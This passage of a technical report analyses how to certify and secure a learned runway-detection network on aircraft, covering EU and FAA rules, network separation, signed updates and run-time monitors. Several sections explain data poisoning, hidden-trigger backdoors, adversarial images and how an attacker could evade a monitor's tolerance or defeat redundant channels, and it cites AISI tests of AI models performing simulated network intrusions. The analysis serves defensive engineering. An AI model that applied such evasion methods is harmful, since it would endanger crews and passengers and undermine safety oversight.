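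Coverage is weak when a specialist company with no aviation approval trains the network under contract, because Part-IS doesn't bind that company directly. The approved organisation has to treat the contractor as an interface that carries risk and use the contract to obtain what it needs, such as access controls, records of who changed which labels, and a right to audit. A large manufacturer can probably insist on such terms with a small supplier. It will find this harder with a large cloud company, and it cannot impose them on the anonymous contributors to a public image collection or a set of pre-trained weights.

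Part-IS also doesn't contain a test for a poisoned data set. It can make tampering harder and easier to trace, and good records would help an investigator identify which models were trained on a suspect batch of images. But an auditor could confirm that the company controls access to its image store without learning whether any of the images are poisoned. Part-IS therefore doesn't replace IS-01, because an applicant who complied only with Part-IS would still lack an argument about the data used to train a particular network. EASA's terms of reference for its AI rulemaking list Part-IS among the related regulations, so the agency may in time connect the two more explicitly.

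### How the EU AI Act reaches an aircraft

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains the plainest legal statement of the second view. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Showing that the model file is the one the provider signed would not be enough to satisfy Article 15.

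But Article 15 applies differently to infusion pumps and aircraft. Medical devices are among the products in the Act's Annex I, Section A. If a learned model is a safety component of a medical device that needs third-party assessment, the Act's requirements bind the maker directly, from 2 August 2028 under the amended timetable. Aviation is in Section B. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that Section B systems are for most purposes not directly subject to the Act, and that the laws for each sector will later incorporate corresponding requirements.

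In aviation, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, originally applied indirectly, through Article 108. That article amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components. Article 108 imposes no duty on the manufacturer of the runway finder.

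Article 108 was the only route until July 2026, when the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies them as Regulation 2026/1744, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that they entered into force on 27 July. The text agreed in May adds the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, which deal with aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. It also makes Article 108 apply from the day the amendments entered into force.

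The same text moves machinery from Section A to Section B. For machinery, the Commission must adopt new rules that ensure the AI Act's requirements are reflected, and these rules must apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements "into account" whenever it adopts the relevant rules, but it has no deadline for adopting any. The legal commitment to AI-specific security rules is therefore firmer for a learned safety function on a factory press than for one on an airliner.

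The Council of the European Union text also complicates the case of a system that only advises, because it narrows the term "safety component". A system fulfils a safety function if its provider *intends* it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, but not if it is meant solely to assist users or add convenience. Being part of a product that safety law regulates is not enough. A manufacturer could describe the runway finder as a guard against landing in the wrong place, or as a convenience for pilots in good weather, and that choice might decide whether the AI Act's instruction covers it. The manufacturer's description matters much less under the aircraft's own security rule, which depends on the harm that interference could cause.

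#### The rules EASA has proposed

EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the AI Act. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that address the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications are meant to support the aviation fields covered by Article 108 first and to allow extension to the others later. To cover the Act's requirements fully, they must address attacks on data and models in some form, because those requirements include Article 15.

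The consultation ran for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal is the first of two steps. Under the plan EASA set out in 2024, the first step creates common AI rules, with means of compliance and guidance, and the second determines what else each branch of aviation needs. In September 2026, EASA still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

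EASA (2026), a paper written for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, arranges its framework under four themes: assurance, explainability, human oversight, and ethics. Security is not a theme, but it appears in the questions the paper advises authorities to ask, such as how a developer protected its data sets and how an operator would detect cyber threats after deployment. This hints that security is a lower priority. One conference paper is thin evidence, but it fits the pattern at the standards committee, where people agree that security matters and work on it second.

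#### A draft standard for all industries

A European standard on the security of AI systems, prEN 18282, is also in draft. Its scope, as given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, closely follows Article 15 and covers poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. More usefully, the draft offers objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves a given goal. In IS-03, EASA asks applicants to show that their measures work well enough but gives little guidance on how well they must work.

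Criteria written for every industry may not suit a landing system. A measure that is adequate for a system that sorts job applications may be far from adequate for one that tells pilots where the runway is. The draft had not been published as a finished standard by June 2026, and compliance with it would not by itself satisfy an aviation authority. However, EASA follows the work of the European committee on AI standards, so parts of the draft could enter aviation guidance.

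### The reply from cost

Opponents of extra evidence can accept that poisoning is possible and still argue that an aircraft programme has a limited number of security engineers, so work on an exotic attack takes time away from likelier ones. They can also argue that much of the new work is existing work renamed.

The charge of duplication has merit, because describing the same control several times doesn't make a system more secure. For example, the applicant might have to describe the access controls on the runway finder's image store in its airworthiness security assessment, in its answer to IS-02, in its Part-IS documents and in its learning assurance records. It might need a fifth description if NPA 2025-07 becomes law.

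EU legislators have accepted a version of this complaint. In explaining the Omnibus, the Council of the European Union text says that late standards and unfinished assessment arrangements had made compliance with the AI Act more burdensome than expected. For Section A products, it lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the Act where the industry's own law already gives equal protection. Equal protection seems the right test for aviation too.

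Some of the demands fail the test, because the existing process was designed to catch accidents. Learning assurance already requires an applicant to check that labels meet its quality requirements. Suppose a developer has a million labelled images and its reviewers recheck a random 1 per cent of them. If careless labelling has spoiled one image in a hundred, the reviewers will find about 100 bad labels in their sample of 10,000, enough to show them there is a problem. If an attacker has altered only 100 of the million images, the reviewers will see one on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance that they will see none. Even if they find one, it will look like an ordinary slip. The review is adequate for its original purpose, but repeating it under a security heading would add nothing. A security engineer would ask different questions, such as who could change labels and whether the changes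 cluster around one airport.

A similar difficulty affects EASA's sensible rule that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Applied to training, the rule would let developers leave the training software unqualified and test the resulting network thoroughly instead, which could save them a lot of money. That approach is reasonable for accidental errors, but fully verifying a network against a backdoor would mean ruling out triggers that no tester has thought of.

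The manufacturers' paper, from the Aerospace Industries Association, addresses the cost problem by proposing assurance levels for the aspects unique to machine learning, comparable to the DAL for safety and the SAL for security measures. It uses a diagram from Wes Ryan of Northrop Grumman that shows three directions in which such levels could rise. One is learning assurance, which the subcommittee takes to include protecting the training data from attack. The paper argues that proportionate requirements help safety as well as budgets, because they keep people from becoming complacent. It also calls for the committees working on AI in aviation to coordinate and avoid overlapping or conflicting standards.

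Under such a scheme, a network that suggests radio frequencies to a pilot, who checks each one, might need little more than controlled access to its data and a signed file. The runway finder would need much more, because a false runway could contribute to a hazardous condition and the pilot may have only seconds to notice it. The subcommittee left the content of each level to the standards committees. They would have to specify how much resistance to attack each level requires, and for that they would need a measure of resistance that engineers and authorities both accept.

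## The view that the system around a networked model should contain it

Engineers would not need to measure a model's resistance to attack if its wrong answers could do no harm. People who take this view therefore treat the model as untrusted. They assume that the runway finder's model will sometimes put the runway in the wrong place, by accident or because of an attack, and they base the safety claim on the parts around it. Separation and gateways limit who can reach the computer and what they can send it. A monitor checks each answer before the crew see it, and a simpler fallback takes over when a check fails.

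Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, compare ways of combining untrusted elements with trusted ones so that the whole is acceptably safe. They write about accidents but suggest that the approach could extend to security. This is harder on a networked platform, because the connections that supply a monitor with independent data also give an intruder a way to reach the monitor.

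### What a connection changes

On 1 June 2026 the FAA published security conditions for the Boeing 757-200, an airliner from the early 1980s. Honeywell had applied to install a digital system that would link the aircraft to airline networks, wireless devices, the internet, satellite services and pilots' tablets. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), the system would open the aeroplane's "previously isolated" networks, systems and databases to outside access, which the existing regulations did not anticipate. Someone now had to show that the old equipment was secure, even though it had not changed.

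The conditions are short and give Honeywell much the same duties as CS 25.1319. They go further by explicitly including access made possible by maintenance, and by covering all adverse effects on functionality and continued airworthiness as well as on safety. The procedures for operators must also keep the safeguards working after later modifications.

The Dassault Falcon 900EX, a business jet that Honeywell is also modifying, received two sets of conditions on 18 June, one for access from outside and one for access by people on board. The second set is needed because the new equipment includes what the Department of Transportation calls a wireless and hardwired network with "hosted application functionality". For access from inside, Honeywell may provide either isolation or protection, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026), and the design must prevent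 inadvertent changes as well as malicious ones. A passenger with an infected phone, for example, could cause an inadvertent change.

The substance of this view dates back to at least 2007, when the FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Boeing 787-8 dealt with unauthorised external access. AIN's *560XL Receives Special Conditions for Cyber Protection* (2018) reported that similar conditions by then applied to most new aeroplanes and to older ones receiving modern flight decks. The FAA skipped the usual comment round for the 757 conditions because earlier rounds had produced no substantive comments. Chemical Facility Security News notes that the 757 conditions are less extensive than the general rule the FAA proposed in 2024.

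These cases matter for a learned model that starts out isolated. For example, the runway finder might win approval in 2030 as a box with its own display, and another company might connect it to the main cockpit displays in 2045. The evidence about training would still hold because the weights are the same, but the security assessment wouldn't, because it left out attackers who couldn't reach the box. The company adding the connection would have to update that assessment, possibly without access to the original. It should also check what "isolated" meant in the original approval. The FAA acknowledges that the 757's domains previously had "very limited connectivity", so they were not completely isolated.

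Physical access to a network can be enough for an authority to require safeguards. In January 2025 Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2025-03* (2025), under the heading "Unsecured maintenance ports", ordered owners of certain Bombardier Global jets to fit locking features to network interfaces. Bombardier had published instructions for the first of these locks in July 2022. The FAA sent its own order to known American owners in July 2025 and published it in February 2026. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reports the FAA's estimate that the order affects 1,313 American aircraft at a cost of $887 each, and gives a deadline of 4 September 2026.

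The FAA said it was addressing an "unsafe condition". If Schwindt's account of how the agency uses that term is right, the FAA thought a person with a cable could do serious harm. The directive is also relevant to the Cologne argument about physical controls. Both authorities were willing to order owners to fit a lock, though neither said what assurance level a lock should be given.

### Keeping traffic apart

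Airliners divide their networks into domains. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2013) for the Boeing 777 name three: aircraft control, airplane information services, and passenger entertainment. The runway finder belongs in the control domain because it feeds the cockpit displays. It gets the GPS position and phase of flight from other computers in that domain, but it has to send recorded images to the information domain for the in-service checks that EASA wants, and new terrain data and model files have to come in from there.

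The outgoing images can use a one-way link such as a data diode, which is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no return path. An intruder in the information domain can't send anything back along it, whatever software they use. The sender gets no confirmation that an image arrived, so it has to transmit important data twice or add error-correcting codes. An engineer reviewing the images a week later can tolerate a few missing frames.

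A gateway needs to filter incoming traffic. Phase of flight takes only a handful of values, so the gateway can reject any message with the wrong length, an unlisted value or an implausible rate. A terrain database is a large structured file, and a gateway can check its signature and format but cannot easily check whether a mountain is in the right place. Attackers can also target the code that reads the file. A gateway that accepts complicated files therefore gives much weaker protection than one that accepts only six possible values, although both would look the same on a network diagram.

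Some separation comes from the wiring. On the older ARINC 429 data bus, each pair of wires has one transmitter, and receivers cannot reply on that pair. On newer switched networks, a fixed table determines which computer may send to which and how fast, and the switch drops all other traffic. This stops a compromised maintenance unit from flooding the runway finder with traffic, but it doesn't stop a computer that the table permits to send from sending false data.

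Designers may therefore want messages to carry an authentication code, a short value that only the holder of a secret key can compute. If each message also includes a counter, the device receiving it can reject replayed copies of earlier messages. An ARINC 429 word has only 32 bits, most of them already in use, so adding authentication means spreading a message over several words or moving to a newer bus. But the code on a position message would prove only that the GPS receiver sent it. If someone is broadcasting false satellite signals, the GPS receiver will compute a false position and send it with a valid code.

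Applications increasingly share a computer. A partitioning operating system gives each one a fixed region of memory and a fixed slice of time, perhaps 40 milliseconds in every 100 for the runway finder, so that a fault or an intruder in another application cannot overwrite the network's weights or use its processor time. This isolation is harder to maintain for neural networks because they often run on graphics processors, which can read and write main memory directly and so bypass the main processor's protection unless other hardware checks them. Processor cores may also share memory channels, in which case heavy memory use by another application can delay the network's output even if that application stays within its own region. Designers have to limit and test that interference, and the monitor is safest on a separate computer.

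### The update path

A networked aircraft may receive new model files by radio. The developer sends a file to the airline, whose ground server passes it to a server in the aircraft's information domain, and a loading program then installs it in the runway finder. The developer's signature has to stay intact along the whole route, and the runway finder itself has to check it. If only the gateway checks the signature, anyone who gets past the gateway can install any file.

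A valid signature doesn't stop an attacker from reinstalling last year's model, which is also signed and which the attacker may know how to mislead. The box therefore needs a record of the oldest version it may accept, though this complicates matters for an airline with a good reason to go back to an earlier one. The weights must also match the code that crops the images and the limits in the monitor, so it makes sense for the developer to sign them all as one configuration. The loader can be set to work only when the aircraft is on the ground with its engines off, and a technician can confirm the part number before release to service.

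Remote updates shorten the time that a known weakness stays in the fleet. They also let someone who steals the signing key reach every aircraft in one night, whereas reaching each one through its maintenance port might take months. Staged release, in which the airline updates a few aircraft first and waits before updating the rest, reduces that danger. It works less well against a backdoor, because a file with a hidden trigger will behave normally on the first few aircraft.

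The monitor's software should have a different signing key from the network's, held by different people. Otherwise, anyone who steals one key can replace both the network and the monitor meant to catch its mistakes.

### Monitors and fallbacks

Fenn and colleagues start from a design with no monitor, in which the learned function must meet the entire safety requirement alone. They think this design is unlikely to be acceptable above the lowest levels, partly because engineers have no broadly accepted way to work out how often a learned component will fail dangerously.

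Adding a monitor changes the development levels. Under ARP4754A, the aviation standard for developing aircraft systems, a designer can build a simple monitor to DAL A and the complicated function it checks to DAL C. For the runway finder, whose failure is hazardous rather than catastrophic, the monitor would need level B. The network could remain at C, the highest level that EASA's guidance and the draft ED-324 allow.

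Designers use a monitor to catch wrong outputs and a backup channel to cover missing ones. In the classic backup design, the main channel must detect its own fault and disengage, but a network given deceptive inputs may still report high confidence. Fenn and colleagues therefore consider combining the two, an approach known as run-time assurance. A monitor with trusted inputs checks the learned function, and a switch hands over to a conventional alternative when a check fails. The monitor, switch and alternative form a wrapper, which must have a higher assurance level than the function inside.

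Where the wrapper has to reach level A, current practice sets three conditions. First, the learned function must reach at least level C, and the designer may claim the reduction from A to C only once in the whole design. Second, the monitor must detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions. Third, no failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail. Fenn and colleagues thought that partitioning could keep the monitor independent but doubted whether the other two conditions were feasible. Level C looks more achievable than it did in 2023, since ED-324 would provide a route to it, but complete detection does not.

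The difficulty depends on what the monitor checks. It can check each incoming image and reject any unlike the training images, but many such monitors are themselves learned, which raises the original problem again. A deliberately misleading image may also look ordinary. Fenn and colleagues class such inputs among the "surprises" that are hard to write a specification for.

Checking the output is easier in this case because runways don't move. With simple arithmetic, the monitor can compare the network's answer with a position calculated from the aircraft's GPS and the runway's surveyed coordinates. The designer must then choose how much disagreement to tolerate. As an invented example, suppose the runway is 45 metres wide and ordinary differences between the two positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres.

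| Permitted sideways difference | False alarms from honest differences | Largest shift an attacker can cause unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | About 6 in 10 million comparisons | Just under 15 m, leaving 7.5 m to the runway's edge |
| 5 m | About 1 in 10 comparisons | Just under 5 m |

An attacker who knows the limit can stay inside it, so the monitor caps the size of a deception but doesn't prevent one. Averaging over many frames would allow a tighter limit if the errors changed from frame to frame, but GPS errors can persist for minutes.

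When the check fails, an advisory system can have a very simple fallback, which is to remove the runway symbol and alert the crew, who continue on other instruments or climb away. The fallback has to work even late in the approach. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second on a normal three-degree approach has about 16 seconds left when it is 60 metres above the runway. The monitor also gives an attacker a new way to deny service, since false GPS signals would make a correct runway symbol look wrong. An aircraft with no pilot would need a more capable fallback, assured to the same level as the wrapper.

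Fenn and colleagues ask why a system should carry a network if a conventional fallback can do the whole job. In one collision-avoidance design they discuss, the reason is that networks save memory and power. For the runway finder, a better reason is that a camera doesn't depend on GPS. But the crew need the camera most when GPS is wrong, and that is when a GPS-based monitor will reject the position derived from the camera. The designer can show the crew both positions, marked as conflicting, and let them decide, but they would then have to resolve the conflict close to the ground.

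If the monitor receives the same cropped and corrected picture as the network, the code that prepares the picture needs the monitor's assurance level, and an intruder who altered that code could mislead both. Designs that replace doubtful answers with a cautious default have a related weakness. They usually rely on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, and an adversarial input can produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

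Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation, and cite an automatic system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. This is useful evidence about accidents but not about attacks, because nobody in that case was trying to deceive the monitor.

### Why two channels may not multiply

The attraction of a second channel is arithmetical. Let the network give a dangerously wrong runway in one flight hour in 10,000, and let the monitoring channel fail equally often. If the failures are independent, the chance of both in the same hour is

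10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

which is ten times better than the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition.

In general, the probability that both channels fail is the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has. When the causes are unrelated, such as a worn connector in one channel and a lightning strike on the other, the first failure barely changes the probability of the second. But an attacker who sets out to deceive both channels makes the second failure nearly certain once the first has occurred, so the second channel adds almost no protection during the attack.

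Even rare shared causes can invalidate the calculation. If a fraction *c* of the network's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor, the combined probability is roughly *c* × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁸. To stay within 10⁻⁷, *c* must be below 0.0009, which means that at most about one network failure in 1,100 can have a shared cause, deliberate or not.

After 10⁻⁸ for accidental failures, the same budget leaves room for 9 × 10⁻⁸ successful attacks per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3 million hours a year would use that up with one attack every three or four years. But nobody could defend such a rate as an estimate, because there might be no successful attacks for a decade and then attacks on every landing at one airport on the same evening. Airworthiness security standards sensibly grade the difficulty of an attack and do not require an estimate of its frequency. The 10⁻⁸ is a legitimate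 result for accidental failures, but a manufacturer should not use it in the security argument.

Defenders of containment reply that two channels can still help if no single action can defeat both. This requires sensors that work on different physical principles and are reached by separate routes.

| Second channel beside the camera and network | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Another network using the same camera | One pattern beside the runway, if it misleads both networks |
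| Another camera and network from a different supplier | Possibly the same pattern, since both cameras view the same scene |
| GPS and a runway database, on the same avionics network | One intruder who can send to both, or one stolen signing key |
| GPS and a runway database, with separate wiring, loading tools and keys | A misleading pattern *and* false satellite signals that agree with it |

The attack in the last row is much harder to carry out. The two deceptions have to point to the same wrong place at the same time, and the attacker needs radio equipment as well as access to the runway. An inertial unit would make the attack harder still. It senses the aircraft's own motion without receiving radio signals, so it could expose a sudden jump in GPS position. But its position estimate drifts, so a slow enough deception might go undetected.

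Using dissimilar sensors for the monitor and the main system can reduce safety when there is no attacker. Fenn and colleagues report that proponents of model-centred assurance, a rival architecture, argue that the main system will always have better sensors than its monitor, so the monitor should share them. This is a reasonable argument for conditions such as fog or low sun, but if both rely on the same sensor, an attacker has to deceive only one. The designer of a networked system has to weigh ordinary safety against security, and it may be best to let the monitor use both the shared camera and a source unrelated to it.

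Separate channels can also be linked through the people who maintain or supply them, and these links rarely appear on a wiring diagram. If a technician loads software onto both computers from one laptop, or a supplier keeps both signing keys in one office, an attacker who compromises that laptop or office could reach both channels.

### What the car rules add

Carmakers have faced this problem at a larger scale. UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system before it can get a vehicle type approved. The regulation took effect in 2021 and has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must keep its risk assessment current, watch for attacks on vehicles in use, check whether its protections still work against new threats, and report to the authority at least once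 a year. A companion regulation, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates.

Manufacturers generally use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 for this work. Engineers list the ways to attack a component, rate the harm and feasibility of each, and derive a risk from those ratings. One of the standard's methods rates feasibility by attack route, with attacks over a wide-area network scoring highest and those that need physical access scoring lowest. Connecting a component therefore raises its rated risk even if nothing inside it has changed. The FAA's conditions treat the 757 in much the same way.

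Neither text sets a separate test for learned models, such as one that reads road signs from a camera, so both leave the same gap as the aircraft rules. They are stronger after approval. The FAA's conditions require the applicant to show compliance at approval and to provide procedures that operators can follow. Regulation 155 places a continuing, auditable duty on the manufacturer, the only party likely to understand both the model and the gateway. EASA comes closer to this than the FAA does, because it expects manufacturers to assess unforeseen threats.

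Other parts transfer badly. Anyone can buy a car and spend a year taking it apart, so restricting physical access protects cars less than it protects aircraft at an airport. However, a car that detects an attack can often slow down and stop, while an aircraft has to keep flying, so the quality of its fallback matters more and quick updates are riskier.

### When attacks become cheaper

An aircraft may fly for 30 years, so a rating of how hard it would be to attack is a forecast. Recent results suggest that the part of the rating based on the attacker's skill is quickly becoming outdated.

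The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can break into simulated networks. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. The model failed a second test, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment, though the institute noted that it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

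An attack that succeeds three times in ten is still a threat because software can easily repeat it. If the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. A real defender might notice the first failure and block further attempts. AISI's simulations had no active defenders or defensive tools, and neither included an aircraft. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute as saying that testers had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it network access.

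In *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found no reports of a successful cyberattack on avionics, but it expected growing interconnection to create more opportunities. The results from the simulated corporate network apply most directly to the ground end of the update path, where an airline's maintenance server and a developer's build computers sit on similar networks. GAO lists poor separation of networks, default passwords and insecure supply chains among the weaknesses behind reported incidents in aviation.

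Easier access to expertise weakens some barriers more than others. A gateway that relies on nobody finding a flaw in 200,000 lines of code becomes less secure as flaws get easier to find. A fibre with no return path stays just as effective, as does a locked port that someone has to visit in person. Small monitors also hold up fairly well, because engineers can examine or even mathematically verify a few hundred lines. This favours basing the main security claim for the runway finder on physical one-way links, separate keys and a simple check, with the complicated filter as an additional layer.

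It also means that a likelihood estimate should include a date and a list of what would invalidate it. Congress took a step in this direction with the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. According to GAO, the act directs the FAA to establish a process and timeline for regularly screening software-based aircraft systems for signs of compromise. For the runway finder, such a screen could compare the stored weights with the approved file every night, which would catch a replaced model by morning. A model signed with a stolen key would be harder to catch, because it would look approved unless the airline compared it with a list that the developer keeps elsewhere.

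## Whether a remotely hosted model may support a safety function

An airline needs a model's file to compare it with an approved copy. With remote hosting, the file stays on the provider's servers and the airline sees only the model's answers. Public authorities have published two pieces of advice that bear on whether such a model may support a safety function, and a designer could easily follow one and not the other.

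The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) is the more permissive. Its *Safety and Security of Cloud Computing* (CAP 3254, 2026) covers aviation and space systems that use cloud services for safety-related functions. A designer may rely on such a service if its loss, degradation or corruption would not lead to an "unassessed unsafe condition". The CAA also expects the system to keep meeting its safety objectives when the service fails. This rules out assessing an unsafe condition and then ignoring it, which the quoted wording alone would allow.

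The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, are more restrictive. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI used with computers that monitor or control physical equipment in places such as dams and water-treatment works. The agencies warn that AI such as a large language model "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They think AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can give operators plausible but false information.

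### Judging the function or the technology

The CAA judges a cloud service by what it does and how much the safety argument depends on it, regardless of the technology behind it. A language model that advised a crew could in principle be acceptable if the aircraft stayed safe without it and something reliable caught its mistakes. CISA and its partners object to language models themselves, at least for making safety decisions, wherever the model runs.

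The runway finder falls between these positions because it is a neural network that processes images. The words "such as" leave the scope of the warning unclear, but the agencies accept that learned models already run close to machinery. They arrange their examples by the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing industrial networks into levels, from sensors at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Some controllers at level 1 run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help keep a process in a known safe state. Language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The warning therefore probably does not rule out all learned models in safety functions.

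The agencies' advice on connections is harder to follow for a remote runway finder. They prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network and give the AI system no persistent access back in. This suits their example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, because an engineer can read the prediction on an office computer. A remote runway finder has to send answers into the cockpit several times a second, which requires the kind of inbound path they want owners to avoid. The agencies also advise owners to ask whether a product can run on the premises, and to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop.

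An applicant could not get approval just by following either document. The agencies describe their advice as voluntary, and the CAA's guidance does not replace certification rules. The CAA lists drone operators, air traffic services and space operators among the guidance's intended users, but not designers of equipment for airliners. It consulted on a draft from 19 May to 24 June 2026 and says the content may become linked to CAP 670, its safety requirements for air traffic services. If the guidance becomes binding, it will probably do so first for ground-based air traffic services.

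### Layers, properties and commands

The CAA divides a cloud-supported system into three layers. The *edge layer* contains the equipment on or near the vehicle, which performs time-critical functions such as stabilisation and collision avoidance. The *communication layer* consists of the radio, satellite and ground networks, and the *cloud layer* provides computing, storage and coordination. In the remote runway finder, the camera and display are in the edge layer, and the neural network is in the cloud layer.

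Safety and security share four properties in this scheme, since an accident or an attacker could take away any of them.

| Property | Meaning | How the remote runway finder could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Data, software and behaviour stay accurate and complete, with no unauthorised change | An intruder alters an image on its way to the server |
| Availability | The service is accessible when the operation needs it | Someone jams the radio link, or the data centre loses power |
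| Authenticity | Each party can verify the users, devices and services it deals with | An attacker's server answers in place of the real one |
| Timeliness | Information arrives within the time that the safety argument assumes | A correct answer arrives after the aircraft has moved on |

The list matches experience in other industries. An Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) report on operational technology includes delayed information and false readings among the possible effects of a cyber incident. The CAA adds confidentiality where a leak could help someone attack the system later, as a leaked copy of the model would.

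The CAA also says that a vehicle should act on a remote command only if the data are fresh enough, the signature is valid, the source has the authority to send it, and the exchange has not overrun its time budget. If any condition fails, the vehicle stays in a local, conservative mode. A runway position is advice, not a command, but the display software could apply the same checks before drawing the symbol.

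These checks would stop an impostor or a replayed answer but not a false answer from a server that an intruder controls, so the aircraft would still need an onboard monitor.

### Finding the hazards

To find out what could go wrong, the CAA combines three methods that engineers often use separately.

In a *functional hazard assessment* (FHA), engineers list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped, ran late or gave a wrong result. They then set limits, such as how old an answer can be before the runway finder's display must stop using it.

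In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers ask how each component can fail and trace the effect on the system's functions. In a cloud system, the components include message queues, access tokens and the software that starts and stops servers. A queue might build up a two-second backlog, or a certificate might expire during an approach.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) treats the system as a set of control loops and looks for actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation, even if no component has broken. Its security version, STPA-Sec, adds deliberate causes such as forged credentials. Suppose the cloud's scheduling software shuts down half the servers late at night to save money because traffic is light. The software is working as intended, but six aircraft that arrive together after a storm may then wait too long for answers. An attacker who can influence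 the scheduler could cause the same shortage on purpose.

Engineers use the severity of each effect, taken from the FHA, to decide which component failures deserve most attention in the FMEA. They then put the worst of those failures into the STPA model to see how the whole system would respond, and turn the results into requirements. Here the requirements might be a minimum number of servers that the scheduler may never go below, and a display that removes the runway symbol when an answer is too old.

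Tests must then show that the requirements work. The CAA wants applicants to rehearse failures such as the loss of the identity service, stale data or a broken backup, and to show that the system stays safe during the failure, the switch to degraded operation and the recovery. Recovery is easy to neglect. For example, if the link returns after ten seconds and the queue delivers the old runway positions from that period, the display must discard them.

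This is a better way to find hazards that cross company boundaries than analysing the aircraft and the cloud separately. But it depends on knowing how the provider's system works. For example, an airline can draw a control loop that includes the provider's scheduler only if the provider explains what the scheduler does.

### What the contract can prove

A *service level agreement* (SLA) is the part of a cloud contract that states the performance the provider promises, usually with measurable targets called service level objectives. If the provider misses a target, the customer typically gets a discount on a later bill. The CAA wants organisations to treat these agreements as assurance evidence when safety depends on the service. They should cover availability, latency, notice of changes, incident response, and the right of operators and regulators to check the provider's claims.

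Each promise in the agreement should also correspond to an assumption in the safety assessment. If the assumption is that an answer arrives within 0.3 seconds, a promise about average monthly response time is of little use, because a good average can include a few very slow answers. Where the agreement can't support an assumption, the designer has to compensate with something under the operator's control, such as local processing or a degraded mode.

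Cloud providers commonly divide security duties with their customers. The provider might protect the buildings and machines while the customer controls its own accounts and data. The CAA accepts this division if the parties document it, including subcontractors' work, but the operator remains responsible for showing that the whole system meets its safety objectives. CISA and its partners also want owners to put AI security duties into cloud contracts, and say an AI vendor should tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. This helps because an ordinary software vulnerability notice might not cover a model that works as built but misplaces runways in snow.

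According to the CAA, certification to a security framework does not by itself show that anyone has dealt with the safety consequences of cloud risks. A certificate under ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, could support a claim that the provider controls who enters its data centre or changes its software, but it does not cover how a neural network responds to low sun. The operator has to check what the certificate covers and whether that includes the service the aircraft uses.

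The same caution applies to a second provider. The CAA wants anyone claiming that two services are independent to check for shared dependencies, such as an identity service or a telecommunications line.

The CAA says it gives no specific guidance on assuring AI or machine learning, but that where a model influences a safety-related function, assurance should consider the version and configuration in use, the quality and relevance of the data its behaviour depends on, its known limitations, and whether its performance could drift. Drift happens when conditions change from those in the training data, for example when airports replace their runway lights. Changes to the model or its data need testing, change control and a way to reverse them, in proportion to their importance.

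That is sensible, but it only lists subjects. An applicant would still have to look elsewhere for a method of judging how much drift is too much or how well the network resists misleading images.

### Late answers and missing ones

An aircraft on approach at 70 metres per second travels 42 metres in 0.6 seconds. If the runway finder takes that long to reply, the position it gives is 42 metres behind the aircraft and, on a normal three-degree path, about 2.2 metres too high.

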